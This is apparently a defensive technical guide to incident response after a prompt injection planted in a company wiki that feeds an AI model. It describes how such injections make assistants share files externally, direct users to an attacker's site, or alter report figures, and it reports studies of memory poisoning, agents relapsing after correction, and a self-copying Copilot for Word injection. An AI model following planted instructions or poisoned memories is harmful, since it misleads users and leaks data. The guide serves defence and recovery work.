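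4. **Choose the trusted version.** This is the latest version that passed review and does not contain the bad edit. A second reviewer should read it again, in case the first one missed something.
5. **Republish it as a new version.** Save the text of version 41 as version 44 and leave versions 42 and 43 in the history. A higher number also keeps the restored text from looking like a rollback attack to software that rejects older releases.
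6. **Rebuild what the software made from the page.** Delete all chunks and vectors from versions 42 and 43, along with any stored copy of their extracted text. Rewrite every graph description that drew on them, including descriptions merged with text from other pages.
7. **Clear cached answers.** Some assistants store answers to common questions and reuse them. If the company cannot tell which of these used the page, it should delete every answer stored since Monday at 10:00.
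8. **Test the result.** Search the index for the planted wording, then remove the blocking rule in a test copy of the assistant and ask the questions that used to retrieve the page. The tester should inspect the retrieved passages as well as the answers, because a model that rarely follows the instructions will usually answer normally.

If the tests find nothing, the company can lift the block for everyone. It should repeat the tests after the next synchronisation, which could bring the injected text back from a source that nobody has cleaned. Conversations that already contain the page's text, and copies in an agent's memory, must be cleaned separately.

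### Deleted text that stays in the index

Deleting a page from the wiki would not replace these steps. RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed this in 2024 with Copilot for Microsoft 365, which searched an index of documents stored in SharePoint. They deleted a false sales report and kept asking Copilot about sales until its answer changed. For a short time, Copilot still gave the false figures and cited a link that no longer worked, so a user could not open the document to check it or find out who had written it.

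The researchers measured how long the deleted material continued to appear in answers:

| What they removed | Average time it remained |
|---|---|
| A malicious document | 42 seconds |
| The false text, keeping the document | 74 seconds |
| A harmless document | 164 seconds |
| Text from a harmless document | 183 seconds |

In both comparisons, text lasted longer when the document remained. Restoring a wiki page is closer to this case, since the page stays and only its text changes. Copilot refused to generate a new document from a completely deleted file.

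RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the delay to Copilot answering from an index of stored copies that was updated only periodically. Its check on finished answers did not test whether a source still existed. The delay was only minutes in their test, but it depends on how often the index updates. If the company's synchronisation runs once a day at 10:00, a page restored on Wednesday at 16:30 would remain wrong in the index for 17 and a half hours. The procedure therefore blocks the page in the search software before anyone repairs it.

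The timings are for one product in 2024, and Microsoft may have changed its indexing since then. A company can measure the delay in its current system by publishing a harmless page containing an invented word, deleting the page, and timing how long the word still appears in search results. It should then repeat the test, removing only the word and keeping the page.

### Putting the phone number back

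Returning to version 41 removes the attacker's instructions, but it also removes the phone number that an honest colleague corrected in version 43. Technicians would then get the old number again. The company can restore the safe text first and add the correction in a second step:

| Version | Text | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Approved text with the old phone number | Uses it as the trusted version |
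| 42 | Version 41 plus the attacker's instructions | Keeps it as evidence |
| 43 | Version 42 plus the new phone number | Keeps it as evidence |
| 44 | Exactly the text of version 41 | Publishes it immediately |
| 45 | Version 44 plus the new phone number | Publishes it after review |

To make version 45, software takes the difference between versions 42 and 43 and applies it to version 44:

version 45 = version 44 + (version 43 − version 42).

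Version 44 has the same text as version 41 and therefore the same content hash, so the approval software can confirm automatically that the restoration introduced no changes. Version 45 contains new text and needs its own approval.

The reviewer should check the phone number against a staff directory or call it, because the colleague made her edit while viewing a page the attacker had changed and could have copied something from it in good faith. If she had rewritten one of the attacker's sentences instead of changing a separate line, software could not separate the two edits cleanly, and a person would have to rewrite the correction.

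The same work grows quickly when a bad edit stays unnoticed. If colleagues had made 20 honest changes after version 42, someone would have to review all 20 in order, because later changes may depend on earlier ones. The company can start with changes that affect safety, such as pressure limits, and leave spelling corrections until later.

### The latest backup may contain the attack

A backup preserves whatever the wiki contained at the time, including planted text. Suppose the company backs up the wiki every night at 02:00. Tuesday's backup contains version 42, which includes the attacker's instructions, and Wednesday's backup contains them too. The most recent backup without them is Monday's, but restoring the whole wiki from it would also discard about 100 other edits, at the earlier rate of 40 a day.

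For a single page, the version history is therefore more useful than a backup. Backups become necessary if the attacker has deleted or altered the history itself. A backup made at time *b* is free of the known bad edit only if

b < t,

where *t* is the time when the bad text first entered the system that the company backed up. The wiki and the index have different values of *t*. The text entered the wiki on Monday at 09:00 but reached the index at 10:00, so an index backup from 09:30 would be clean while a wiki backup from the same minute would not.

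The company may also have no clean backup left. If it keeps backups for 30 days and discovers a bad edit after 45 days, every remaining copy contains the bad text. Even a backup from before the known edit could contain an earlier bad edit that nobody has found. After any restoration, the software should compare each page's hash with the approved hashes, and someone should check that the backup has not reactivated the hijacked account's old password.

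### When the restored text is out of date

Restoring a very old version, for instance one from before the account's owner joined the company, replaces a possible attack with outdated text, which can also mislead the model. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured this harm with 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. The old documents had all been correct once, and nobody had tampered with them.

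The researchers counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any document, then added one outdated document to the prompt. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model gave a wrong answer in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. An instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Many RAG systems contain such an instruction because the operator wants answers to come from the documents. In a separate test, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model.

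In these tests, the models had their own correct knowledge that could have contradicted the document. A model without such knowledge of a company's private facts would probably repeat an outdated value from the wiki even more often, although the study did not test this.

For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the advice changed and one after. Changing the date alone altered the models' answers only slightly. When the prompt explicitly stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47 cases when this information appeared in a sentence and in all 50 when it appeared in a table. Smaller models improved less.

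The researchers also tried ranking newer documents higher in the search results. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could favour outdated documents. Republishing an old version creates this problem. Version 44 has Wednesday's date, although its text is as old as version 41, so a search that prefers recent pages would rank the old text higher. The software should keep the original approval date with the restored text and rank it by that date.

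The company can limit the harm by choosing the latest version it has good reason to trust, and it should list what has changed on the page since then. If a later edit replaced a pressure limit, the restored page can state the date the old limit stopped applying while the new one awaits approval. If nobody can confirm which limit is correct, the page should stay out of the index, and technicians should use the manufacturer's manual.

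## Finding and re-evaluating the affected sessions

Blocking the page on Wednesday at 16:00 protects the next technician who asks about the machine. But the attacker's instructions have been in the index for 54 hours, and the assistant may already have repeated or acted on them. The company therefore has to find the affected sessions, meaning the conversations and agent runs whose prompt, memory or inputs contained text from the bad edit or from something derived from it. For each one, it has to work out what the assistant would have done without that text.

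### What the logs must contain

Both tasks depend on records that the software made at the time:

| What to record | What an investigator uses it for |
|---|---|
| The question and the search results | Find sessions that retrieved the page |
| Page identifier, version and hash of each chunk in the prompt | Find sessions in which the model received the changed text |
| System prompt, conversation history and order of the parts | Rebuild the prompt |
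| Model version and sampling settings | Rerun the session on the same model |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and output | See what the assistant did, and supply the same outputs in a rerun |
| Reads and writes of memory, files and pages | Follow the text into later sessions |
| The user, the answer and the time | Contact the people who received a bad answer |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees held 900 sessions with the assistant during the 54 hours. The page appeared in the search results of 120 sessions, and the changed passage reached the prompt in 45. If the logs contain no search results, the company has to examine all 900 sessions, which takes 150 hours at ten minutes each. If the logs contain only page identifiers, it has to examine 120, which takes 20 hours. If they also contain chunk hashes and versions, it has to examine only the 45, which takes seven and a half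 hours.

Such records need little space. The record of a prompt with 20 chunks takes about two kilobytes if each chunk's entry takes 100 bytes, and the software can rebuild the whole prompt later if it keeps one copy of every chunk's text. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records each model call, tool call and routing decision of an agent. It added a median of 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per step. The tool also removes passwords and personal data before it stores anything, which protects users but prevents investigators from exactly rebuilding prompts that contained such data.

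Many agents' logs are too coarse for this work. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) gives the example of GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that had produced a report with false information. Its log contained the user's task, the research plan, the web pages visited and the requests to the model's provider. An analyst could use it to rule out the web pages and a model error, which left a poisoned knowledge base as the likely cause. But the log did not show which of possibly hundreds of documents was poisoned.

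The analyst then turned to the source code, which had 1,895 function calls that might have brought in outside text. The analyst could use the log to narrow these only to 1,518. Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that narrows the search by the kind of source each call reads from. It identified the right call in all eight test incidents, which covered five applications. However, if the developers never logged that call's inputs, the tool can only show them where to add logging for the next incident. The tests also did not include agents in which the model chooses each next step, which are the hardest to reconstruct.

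An attacker who can edit the log can hide sessions from the search. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works they reviewed. The company should send its logs to a store where neither the assistant nor ordinary editors can change old entries.

### Microsoft's guidance and audit records

Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in June for investigating incidents in Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services. Investigations have three stages, which Microsoft calls scope, context and signal. Investigators first establish who used the assistant, when, and through which service. They then look at which resources the assistant accessed and whether that was normal. Finally, they consider alerts, such as a detected prompt injection, as part of the wider sequence of events. They also check which agents the company has deployed, what data each may access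 and how it used that access.

How far an investigator can get depends on what the audit log contains. Microsoft's documentation of the log lists these fields:

| Investigator's question | Field in the audit record |
|---|---|
| Which files did the assistant read? | Yes: identifier, name, address and type of access for each |
| Which version of the file? | None listed |
| Which passage reached the prompt? | None listed |
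| Did software detect an injection? | Yes, separately for each file (indirect) and each user prompt (direct) |
| Which model answered? | Yes: name, version and provider |
| What did the user ask, and what was the answer? | Message identifiers only |

According to TechInformed, the playbook directs investigators to two other Microsoft tools, eDiscovery and DSPM for AI, for the text of prompts and answers.

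In the wiki example, the record has version fields for the model, the agent and its plugins but not for the document, so an investigator could only infer the document's version by comparing the time of the session with the file's history. That inference is unreliable close to an edit, because the assistant may have answered from an older indexed copy, as Copilot did in the tests by RoyChowdhury and colleagues.

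The injection flag can help a company discover an attack, but it is a poor way to find all the affected sessions. Microsoft says that Copilot automatically blocks or ignores an injection it detects, and that Microsoft's Defender security software then shows the flag with a reference to the malicious file. In a flagged session, the protection therefore probably worked. The model was most likely to follow the planted text in sessions where the detector missed it, and those sessions have no flag. Once the company has identified the malicious file, it should search for every session that accessed it, flagged or not.

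The search for affected sessions has to cover more than one field in each record. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a sample record from a Word session in which the list of accessed resources is empty and the open document appears only in a separate field for the user's context. An investigator who searched only the accessed resources would miss this session.

The records also expire. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft keeps them for 180 days, and only if the customer has turned on paid logging. TechInformed reports that some agents do not require users to log in, so the company may not know whom to warn.

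### Following the text through reads and writes

Searching for sessions that read the page finds the directly affected ones. It misses a session that read a summary of the page, or a memory that the assistant saved after reading it. To find these too, the company can treat its logs as a graph. The nodes are page versions, chunks, generated descriptions, model calls, answers, memory entries and files. An arrow leads from one node to another if the second received or was made from the first. The affected set is everything that can be reached from version 42 by following arrows:

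A = {x : the graph has a path from version 42 to x}.

Software can find this set with a standard breadth-first search:

1. Mark version 42 as affected and put it in a queue.
2. Take the next item from the queue.
3. Look up everything that received this item or was made from it, such as later page versions, chunks, model calls, answers and saved files.
4. Mark each of these that has no mark yet, add it to the queue, and store the arrow that led to it.
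5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.
6. List every session that contains a marked model call.

The search visits each item and arrow at most once, so it is fast even for a large log. The stored arrows show why each session is on the list. Making each model call a separate node also preserves the order of events. If a session saved a note at 11:00 and first retrieved the bad passage at 11:10, no arrow leads from the passage to the note. Calls after 11:10 are affected as long as the passage, or an answer based on it, is still in the conversation.

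The arrows between page versions should connect each version to the one its text came from, even if that isn't the previous version. Version 43 started from version 42, so it is affected. Version 44 came later but is unaffected because it copies the text of version 41.

Suppose one of the 45 sessions wrote a summary of the maintenance procedure to a second wiki page, and five sessions retrieved this summary on Thursday morning. None of the five received the original page, which the company had already blocked. The graph search still finds them, and the number of affected sessions rises to 50.

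The result includes only what the arrows connect, so it misses an answer that a technician pasted into a private email, and any program that copied the page without logging it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the same point about recovery in general, which covers only the known descendants of the bad item. It recommends recording what the investigators checked and what lay outside their control.

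The search can also mark too many sessions, because it treats everything an affected model call produced as affected. If an affected agent had edited a page that most searches return, almost every later session would be on the list, though most might contain no trace of the attack. In that case, the company can examine sessions in order of their distance from version 42, starting with those that received the original text.

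### What each group of sessions needs

Of the 45 sessions with the changed passage in the prompt, suppose that six then called a tool, and that three of those six used it to write to memory or another page. The 900 sessions then divide into five groups:

| What happened in the session | Sessions | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The page was not in the search results | 780 | Nothing, unless the graph search finds derived text in the prompt |
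| The page was in the results, but the changed passage was not in the prompt | 75 | Checks a sample of the stored prompts |
| The passage was in the prompt, and the assistant only answered | 39 | Compares the answer with a rerun, and corrects it if necessary |
| The assistant called a tool but wrote nothing | 3 | Inspects the effects of the call immediately, then reruns the session |
| The assistant wrote to memory or another page | 3 | Does the same, blocks the written text, and traces its readers |

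The sample of 75 checks whether the logs missed any prompts containing the planted sentences, since overlapping chunks might have carried those sentences into a prompt under another chunk's name. If any sampled prompt contains them, the company has to search all 75.

The last two groups are handled first, because an outside party may still be benefiting from a tool call. A person can revoke a shared file link or cancel a scheduled task before anyone understands exactly why the assistant created it. The text that three of the sessions wrote is cleaned up separately.

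The 39 sessions without tool calls still need attention. Microsoft illustrated the risk in March 2026 with a hypothetical case in which a finance analyst asks an assistant to summarise a news article. Instructions hidden in the link make the summary unduly negative. The assistant doesn't send or change anything, but the analyst may make a worse decision because of the summary.

Any affected conversation that is still open should end, because the planted text stays in its history and can influence the next answer. For a long agent run, the company may prefer to return to a point before the text arrived. *ElephantAgent* (2026) tested this with a notice injected into recorded sessions. Without protection, the notice persisted in all ten trials. With protection, in all ten trials, a language model acting as auditor correctly identified the step where the notice had entered, and the system returned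 to the step before it. The auditor flagged none of ten clean sessions. The system also makes the abandoned state unusable, so nobody can resume it by mistake. The sessions had only five steps, so finding the right step may be harder in real work.

### Rewind, repair and replay

The method for re-evaluating a session is older than language models. In the early 2000s, Aaron Brown and David Patterson proposed letting operators undo damage to a computer system by rewinding it to its state before the problem, repairing the cause, and replaying what users did afterwards, so that users keep their legitimate work. They built an email store that worked this way. Warp, a research system from 2011, applied the approach to attacks on web applications. It rolled back the parts of the database that an attack had affected and reran later legitimate actions.

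For the assistant, the repair consists of replacing the bad passage with the trusted one:

1. **Rebuild the prompt in a new session.** Use the logged text, starting with the first question whose prompt contained the changed passage.
2. **Replace the passage.** Put the same part of the trusted version in its place and leave the other retrieved chunks unchanged. Remove any memory entry or description in the affected set.
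3. **Disable the tools.** Record each call that the model proposes without carrying it out. If the model asks to read something, supply the output from the original session.
4. **Run the model.** Let it generate its answer and proposed actions again, including its replies to later questions in the conversation.
5. **Compare.** Look for differences in facts, links, instructions, tool names and tool arguments.

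A new session is necessary because servers often store a model's intermediate calculations to save time. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that after an agent returns to an earlier point in its history, the model can still use stored calculations from the part that was supposed to be discarded.

When the company reruns a session, the choice of trusted version can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the attack. Version 43 contained a corrected phone number that version 41 lacks, so rerunning a session from Tuesday afternoon with version 41 may give the old number. For sessions that received version 43, version 45 is the better replacement once a reviewer has approved it.

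Chawla and Koul's tool can do this kind of partial rerun, reusing the recorded results of some steps and running others live. Replaying every recorded result would only reproduce the original session. In their six test incidents, a full replay could not distinguish faulty code from repaired code, but running the relevant steps live could. They tested changes to an agent's code using simulated models, and did not test document changes or real models.

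Their study also shows two ways a rerun can go wrong. A step that the developers forgot to mark for recording runs live and could, for example, send a real email. The company should block outside connections as well as using the replay software. The model may also make calls that are not in the record, because it is working from different text. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) advises deciding beforehand how to handle such calls. For the wiki, the simplest rule is to stop the run and let a person decide whether the new call is safe to answer.

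Some defences make a similar comparison before any harm occurs. When *AgentSentry* (2026) flags retrieved content as having taken over an agent's next step, it replaces the content with a cleaned copy and generates the step again.

### Random variation and changed models

The same prompt can produce different answers, so a single rerun proves little. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness. The cause is the same kind of rounding that makes recomputed vectors differ slightly. A model on the company's own machine can repeat its output exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed, as Shah observed.

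His solution is to run the session many times and compare how often each outcome occurs. The company needs two sets of runs, one with the bad version and one with the trusted version. For a recorded action *a*, the estimated effect of the planted text is

Δ = P(a | version 42) − P(a | version 41).

Suppose that the company reruns three sessions 20 times with each version:

| Action in the original session | Proposed with version 42 | Proposed with version 41 | Likely explanation |
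|---|---|---|---|
| Shared a file with an outside address | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | The planted text caused it |
| Restarted the monitoring service | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 | The assistant would have done it anyway |
| Closed a ticket | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Unclear |

For the shared file, the 95% confidence intervals are 22–61% with version 42 and 0–16% with version 41, using the Wilson method, as Shah does. These intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. For the closed ticket, the runs provide almost no evidence, and a person has to judge whether closing it was right.

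A small difference is not enough to treat a session as unaffected if the recorded answer was harmful, because a model that rarely follows the planted instructions may not follow them in any of the 20 runs with version 42. The log already records what the assistant told the technician, and the rerun is meant to estimate what it would have said without those instructions.

Reruns can also reveal actions that the assistant failed to take. In Xiao's experiments, false warnings made agents abandon legitimate tasks. If the assistant proposes a repair in most runs with version 41 but did not propose it on Monday, the planted text may have prevented the proposal.

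Running each of the 45 sessions 20 times with both versions takes 1,800 runs, or 45 million input tokens if each run has one 25,000-token prompt. The company could start with the six sessions that called tools, which need 240 runs. It should not try to save money by asking a language model to read the logs and name the cause. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best such method identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. His own method found the right causes in artificial examples with known answers, but he did not measure its accuracy on real incidents.

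Comparing wording automatically is also unreliable. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs with a mode that scores answers by the similarity of their text, and warns that this does not measure meaning. Two answers could differ in one digit of a pressure limit and score almost 100%. Software can extract links, numbers and tool arguments and compare those exactly, but a person should read the remaining differences.

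Another problem is that providers replace their models. The paper on NovaFabric describes rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. If the company uses a newer model for both sets of runs, that model may resist instructions that the old one followed. The two sets would then agree, and the company might wrongly conclude that the original session was safe. A newer model can still help write a corrected answer from the trusted page, but the company needs to check the old answer directly against that page.

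### Confirm, correct, reverse or notify

The comparison leads to one or more of four decisions for each session:

- **Confirm.** The trusted version supports the original answer and actions. The company closes the case and records which version it used.
- **Correct.** The answer was wrong or contained planted instructions. The user receives a new answer that states what changed.
- **Reverse.** The assistant took an action that a person can undo, such as changing a setting. An employee approves and carries out the reversal.
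- **Notify.** Somebody outside the session may have suffered harm, or nobody can undo the action. The company tells the people concerned what happened.

Several of these can apply to one session. If the assistant shared a file by mistake, the company can revoke the link, but it also has to tell the file's owner, because someone may already have downloaded it.

Restoring an agent's earlier state does not undo its actions in other systems, and running the agent again can repeat them. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob, who then makes the agent crash. The software restores the state from before the transfer, and the agent tries again, but the model generates a different reference number, so the bank accepts a second payment. None of the 12 widely used agent frameworks surveyed in the paper guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

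*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, argues that software should record irreversible effects and use that record during a replay instead of repeating the request. Of the 435 works it covers, only 27 provide any way to roll back. A company will probably have to write its own list of which tool actions it can reverse, how, and for how long. Revoking a link works at any time but prevents only later downloads, while recalling an email may work for a few minutes or not at all.

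### Approvals that outlive their evidence

Some assistants have a second model check an answer before a user sees it, and they may store the approval for later use. When the company restores the page, those approvals are still based on text that the company no longer trusts. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, tested whether software detects this. They studied Lightcap, an agent program that publishes an answer only if the answer's hash, the user's request and the requirements for the answer all match an approval.

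Researchers took 65 approved answers and changed only the fingerprint of the supporting evidence, as correcting or withdrawing a source would. The program's publication check still accepted all 65. Its recovery check, which determines whether to restore an earlier answer, rejected all 65 because it compares the evidence. When the researchers added the same comparison to the publication check, that check also rejected all 65. The company can do the same for its own stored answers by including every passage's hash in the approval. Removing version 42 from the manifest would then invalidate every approval that relied on it.

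Alpay and Alpay also tested what happens when software replaces approved answers with rechecked ones. A small model answered 100 questions about short texts, and larger models from the same family then revised each answer three times. After each revision, a checking model judged the new answer, which replaced the old one only if the checking model approved it.

Among the 65 answers that the checker had approved at the start, the share that did not exactly match a reference answer rose from 18.5% to 27.7%. The increase is 9.23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.72 to 19.61, so the true effect could be no change or even a slight improvement. Some of the mismatches were also trivial, such as "4.7 yards per carry" where the reference was "4.7", but others were not. One revision replaced the correct answer, the sculptor Bernini, with Canova, and the checker approved it.

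The checker's leniency helps explain this. In another test, human readers had found unsupported statements in 302 answers, and the checker accepted 291 of them. With a simpler instruction to check only whether the evidence supported every claim, the same model accepted 41. But it also accepted only 66.9% of the supported answers, down from 95.2%.

The revision experiment did not change the source texts, so it does not measure how well a rerun with a restored page would work, but it does give the company a reason not to overwrite old answers automatically. For the 39 sessions that only produced answers, the company should keep each original answer unless it conflicts with the trusted page. An employee should check each replacement against that page before the technician receives it.

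## Removing copies from agent memory and other documents

Restoring the original page does not change copies that the assistant saved elsewhere. In the example, three of the affected sessions saved text that the assistant can read again. One put a summary of the maintenance procedure on a second wiki page. Another saved a memory telling the assistant to send technicians to the attacker's website. The third saved a memory containing both that instruction and the machine's correct inspection interval.

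An agent's memory is a set of notes it keeps from one conversation to the next. The software searches these notes much as it searches the wiki and adds the best matches to the prompt. Microsoft reports that some companies already embed prompts in their material to influence what assistants remember and which sources they recommend.

A saved memory usually has less information about its origin than the page it came from. An agent may then give outside text authority it should not have, which Singh and Singhal (2026) call "provenance laundering". They point out that patching the faulty software, issuing new credentials and restarting the agent all leave the planted memory in place. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes a flaw in Copilot, found by the security company Varonis and since patched by Microsoft. A web page could plant a memory that survived password changes,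 the ending of all sessions and the re-enrolment of the user's device. In the wiki example, revoking the hijacked account likewise leaves the two memories in place.

Saving a text can also make it more harmful. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF with a temporary payment procedure that expires on 30 June. An agent saves the payment details but not the expiry date, so in July it applies the procedure to a new invoice and pays the wrong account.

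### Word documents that became carriers

An agent that writes documents can spread planted text even if it has no memory. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, disclosed such an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, on his blog En Klype Salt. An attacker hides instructions in a document that somebody later uses as source material for a new one. Copilot follows the instructions, which can change the new document's contents, and copies them into that document in hidden form. If a colleague then uses the new document as a source, the same thing can happen again, even if the attacker's original file no longer exists.

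Måløy's demonstration halved the financial figures in a report. He published the mechanism but withheld the wording. Microsoft tried twice to stop the attack before he published:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed it |
| 3 April | Microsoft released the first mitigation, a new editing feature |
| 9 April | Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked, but a new version did |
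| 14 July | Microsoft released the second mitigation, an upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy published, 144 days after his first report |

Joos (2026) reported on 1 August, in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, that no fix had been in place at publication. Telepolis.pl reported in *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* that a further fix was in preparation. As of early October, no successful fix appears to have been publicly reported.

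The disclosure shows that the attack works but gives no success rate. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* says there is no public evidence of its use against real organisations, and nobody has shown that it starts when a user merely opens or shares a file. The user has to draft or edit with Copilot, but does not have to choose the malicious file. Copilot can find it while searching the user's OneDrive for relevant material, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

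Copying makes an injection harder to remove the later it is discovered. Suppose each document or memory entry containing the injected instructions leads to an average of *r* new ones per month, and nobody removes any. After *n* months there would be (1 + *r*)ⁿ, including the attacker's original file. With an illustrative *r* of 0.5, there would be about 11 after six months, and deleting the original would leave about 10.

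Måløy advises users to treat outside documents as untrusted, review them before giving them to Copilot, and check what Copilot writes before anyone reuses it. He also proposes that generated documents carry a record of their sources and of the changes the model made. Telepolis.pl notes that such a record would not prevent an infection but would help trace it later. A company can go further by putting everything the assistant writes through the same approval as an employee's edit, including the check of the extracted text, before indexing it.

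### From a saved memory to a harmful action

MemSecBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, follows planted text through an agent's memory in 310 cases from programming and science, daily life and office work. The researchers ran each case in 24 configurations, combining two agent programs (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three language models. In each case, the agent meets the malicious content during an ordinary task. A user then gives it a harmless task to which the stored content is relevant.

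The table shows the average share of cases that reached each stage. The last column is calculated from these shares.

| Stage | Share of all cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The memory system accepted a write | 91.1% | – |
| The malicious content was in memory afterwards | 84.2% | 92% |
| The agent retrieved it during the later task | 76.1% | 90% |
| The agent adopted it | 53.7% | 71% |
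| The harmful consequence followed | 50.3% | 94% |

Adoption was the only stage that stopped many attacks. Once an agent had adopted the content, the harm nearly always followed.

These figures are not an estimate of the risk from a wiki edit. In some cases the content arrived as a direct instruction in the conversation, which is easier for an attacker than getting it in through retrieval. The second task was also designed to give the agent a natural reason to retrieve the memory. In practice, a planted memory competes with many others in searches. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that this competition made poisoning weaker, but still effective, in memories already full of ordinary conversations.

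Chen and colleagues also tested repair. Starting from a copy of the poisoned memory, they gave the agent the same neutral clean-up request in every case, without telling it which entry was malicious. They then compared the contents of the memory before and after. A repair counted as successful only if the malicious content was gone or harmless and every required honest memory had survived:

| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
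|---|---|
| Malicious content removed, honest memories kept | 56.1% |
| Malicious content removed, honest memories damaged | 30.2% |
| Malicious content still there, honest memories kept | 6.4% |
| Malicious content still there, honest memories damaged | 7.3% |

Agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, so most failures were due to the loss of legitimate memories. An operator who checked only whether the planted text was gone would have wrongly counted almost a third of the cases as successes.

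Repair success depended heavily on the combination of software. With the memory system A-MEM and GPT-5.5, repair succeeded in 93% of cases under OpenClaw but only 24% under Hermes, so a company has to test its own set-up. The researchers ran each case only once per configuration. A language model judged most of the results, and it agreed with human annotators on about 91% of a sample. Small differences between configurations therefore mean little.

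A company that has already traced the bad edit can give a much more precise instruction than the one in this test. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting exactly the right entry and searching again made more than 90% of the previously poisoned responses clean.

### Corrections and revocations that do not hold

Telling an agent that a memory is wrong may not stop it from acting on that memory. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, tested this on three older models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They planted memories telling an agent to prefer a risky version of a tool over a safe one, then explicitly instructed the agent to return to safe behaviour. The agents relapsed in 100% of trials, with all three models and both agent frameworks. With no planted memory, or a harmless one, they never chose the risky tool.

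The correction failed because it left the stored entry unchanged, so later searches could still return it. The planted text in this study came from conversations and concerned the choice of tools, so the rate may differ for instructions from a wiki page, but the cause would be the same. If an employee tells the assistant to ignore the attacker's website, that corrects only the current conversation, and the stored entry could still affect later ones.

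Many memory systems that do record a correction keep the old entry and mark it as invalid, which preserves the history. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether such a mark stops the entry from being used. They loaded five memory systems with an outdated policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy allowed a software release after one review and the new one forbade it. An agent then received an ordinary question and had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The tests covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each pair.

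No system enforced revocation in every case. They failed in three ways:

- The system never recorded that the old policy was invalid.
- It recorded this, but did not show the mark to the application, which therefore could not filter by it.
- It recorded and showed the mark, but its search returned the old policy anyway.

Two of the five systems returned both the revoked policy and the current one. In each, the search ranked the revoked policy higher in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The model received only the text of each entry, not its status, so it could not distinguish the valid policy from the revoked one. One of the two systems, mem0, returned both policies only after the researchers changed a setting, because by default it withheld entries marked as expired.

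Most of the revoked entries were an organisation's own old rules, not an attacker's text, so checking who wrote them would have found nothing wrong. Shen and colleagues built a guard between the agent and its memory that checks validity at every read and withholds entries that are marked as revoked or conflict with their replacement. It worked wherever the mark was visible or the returned entries stated incompatible values. An attacker's instruction often has no replacement to conflict with, so the guard would depend on the mark for the two memories in the wiki example.

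### Scoring a cleanup

A good cleanup has to remove the planted entries, keep the useful ones, and prevent the planted ones from coming back. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, combines all three in one score. Memorywire is a proposed standard format for the requests that agents send to memory systems. Its recovery score is

RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR,

where ER is the share of poison removed, UR is the share of useful memory kept, and RR measures resistance to the poison's return. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of ER and UR. Unlike an ordinary average, it is zero if either value is zero, so neither doing nothing nor deleting everything earns any credit.

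Suppose an agent's memory contains 10 planted entries and 100 useful ones, 60 of them from the wiki. Here, RR is the share of removed entries that stay removed.

| Cleanup | ER | UR | RR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | any value | 0 |
| Delete everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Delete every entry that came from the wiki | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Delete 8 planted and 10 useful entries, but leave a summary from which 4 of the 8 return | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
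| Delete the same entries and the summary | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.85 |

For the fourth cleanup, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 / 1.7 ≈ 0.85. Forgetting one summary multiplies this by 0.5, giving a score of 0.42.

Munirathinam tested seven recovery procedures on a memory with 30 planted entries of five kinds. The best one deleted every entry whose recorded source was untrusted, which eliminated four of the five kinds and scored 0.64. Detectors that examined only the content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. They look for typical attack phrases and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible statements. Munirathinam concludes that provenance and rollback are the effective methods, but reports no separate score for rollback.

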